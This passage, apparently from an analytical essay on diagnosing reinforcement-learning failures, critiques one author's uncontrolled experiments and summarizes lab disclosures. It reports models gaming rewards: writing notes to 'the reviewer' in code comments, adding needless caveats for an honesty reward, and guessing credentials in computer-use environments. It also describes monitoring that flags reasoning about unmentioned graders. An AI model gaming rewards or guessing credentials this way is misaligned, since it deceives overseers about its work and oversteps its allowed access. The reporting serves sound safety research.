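Verma's own runs show how hard the rule is to follow. The second software-repair run added a new clipping rule and a KL penalty at once, and Verma acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment. The fifth run collapsed, and Verma blames its constant learning rate. The sixth used a decaying schedule and stayed stable until step 146, but it also had a lower learning rate, stronger clipping and a stronger KL penalty, any of which could have helped.

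Matching symptoms to a catalog can also create false certainty. Verma's catalog describes the fifth run's failure as a late collapse after about 80 stable steps, but the book's timeline puts that collapse around steps 18 to 22. A postmortem would be more reliable if it also recorded what each hypothesis predicted and which checks contradicted it.

### What laboratories disclose

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a large reinforcement learning run on its model Mythos Preview in response to reward hacking, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behavior, changed the environments and resumed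 training.

The environments were the right thing to fix if they had rewarded these habits. But the post doesn't report restarting the run without changes, so readers can't tell how reliably the behavior would have returned. It also omits the reward curve, the size of any gap between the engines, and the number of affected rollouts.

Checking every environment by hand became difficult as their number grew. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic doesn't say how many had each problem, so the 10% figure doesn't show how often a suspicious environment contained an exploit. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

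Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes using another Claude model to monitor training. The monitor flagged transcripts in which the model being trained reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, it flagged most of the long agentic coding episodes. Anthropic separated coding from other tasks and long episodes from short ones, and found that the rate stayed fairly constant within these groups. Without this separation, a changing mix of tasks could look like a change in behavior. Anthropic thinks that most flagged episodes don't involve cheating, so diagnosing the cause still requires reading the flagged transcripts.

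Some computer-use environments rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related reward hacking spread to environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic audited every environment in the computer-use mix and removed the affected ones from future runs. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also monitored the model's internal activations on training transcripts at large scale.

OpenAI discloses more about how it identified a cause. Its goblin investigation compared rewards for outputs from the same task. OpenAI then removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered the training data, but it doesn't report two training runs that differ only in that reward. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still had the habit of mentioning creatures.

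Reports on openly released models tend to cover optimization failures rather than reward hacking. K2-V2's developers described when they returned to an earlier checkpoint after loss spikes, and LongCat-Next's developers published the gaps between training and inference engines that set off collapses. To test the full procedure on one incident, an outside researcher would need the rollouts, independent scores, engine gaps and matched restarts from the same run. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and it plans to publish findings about model behavior regularly outside its system cards.
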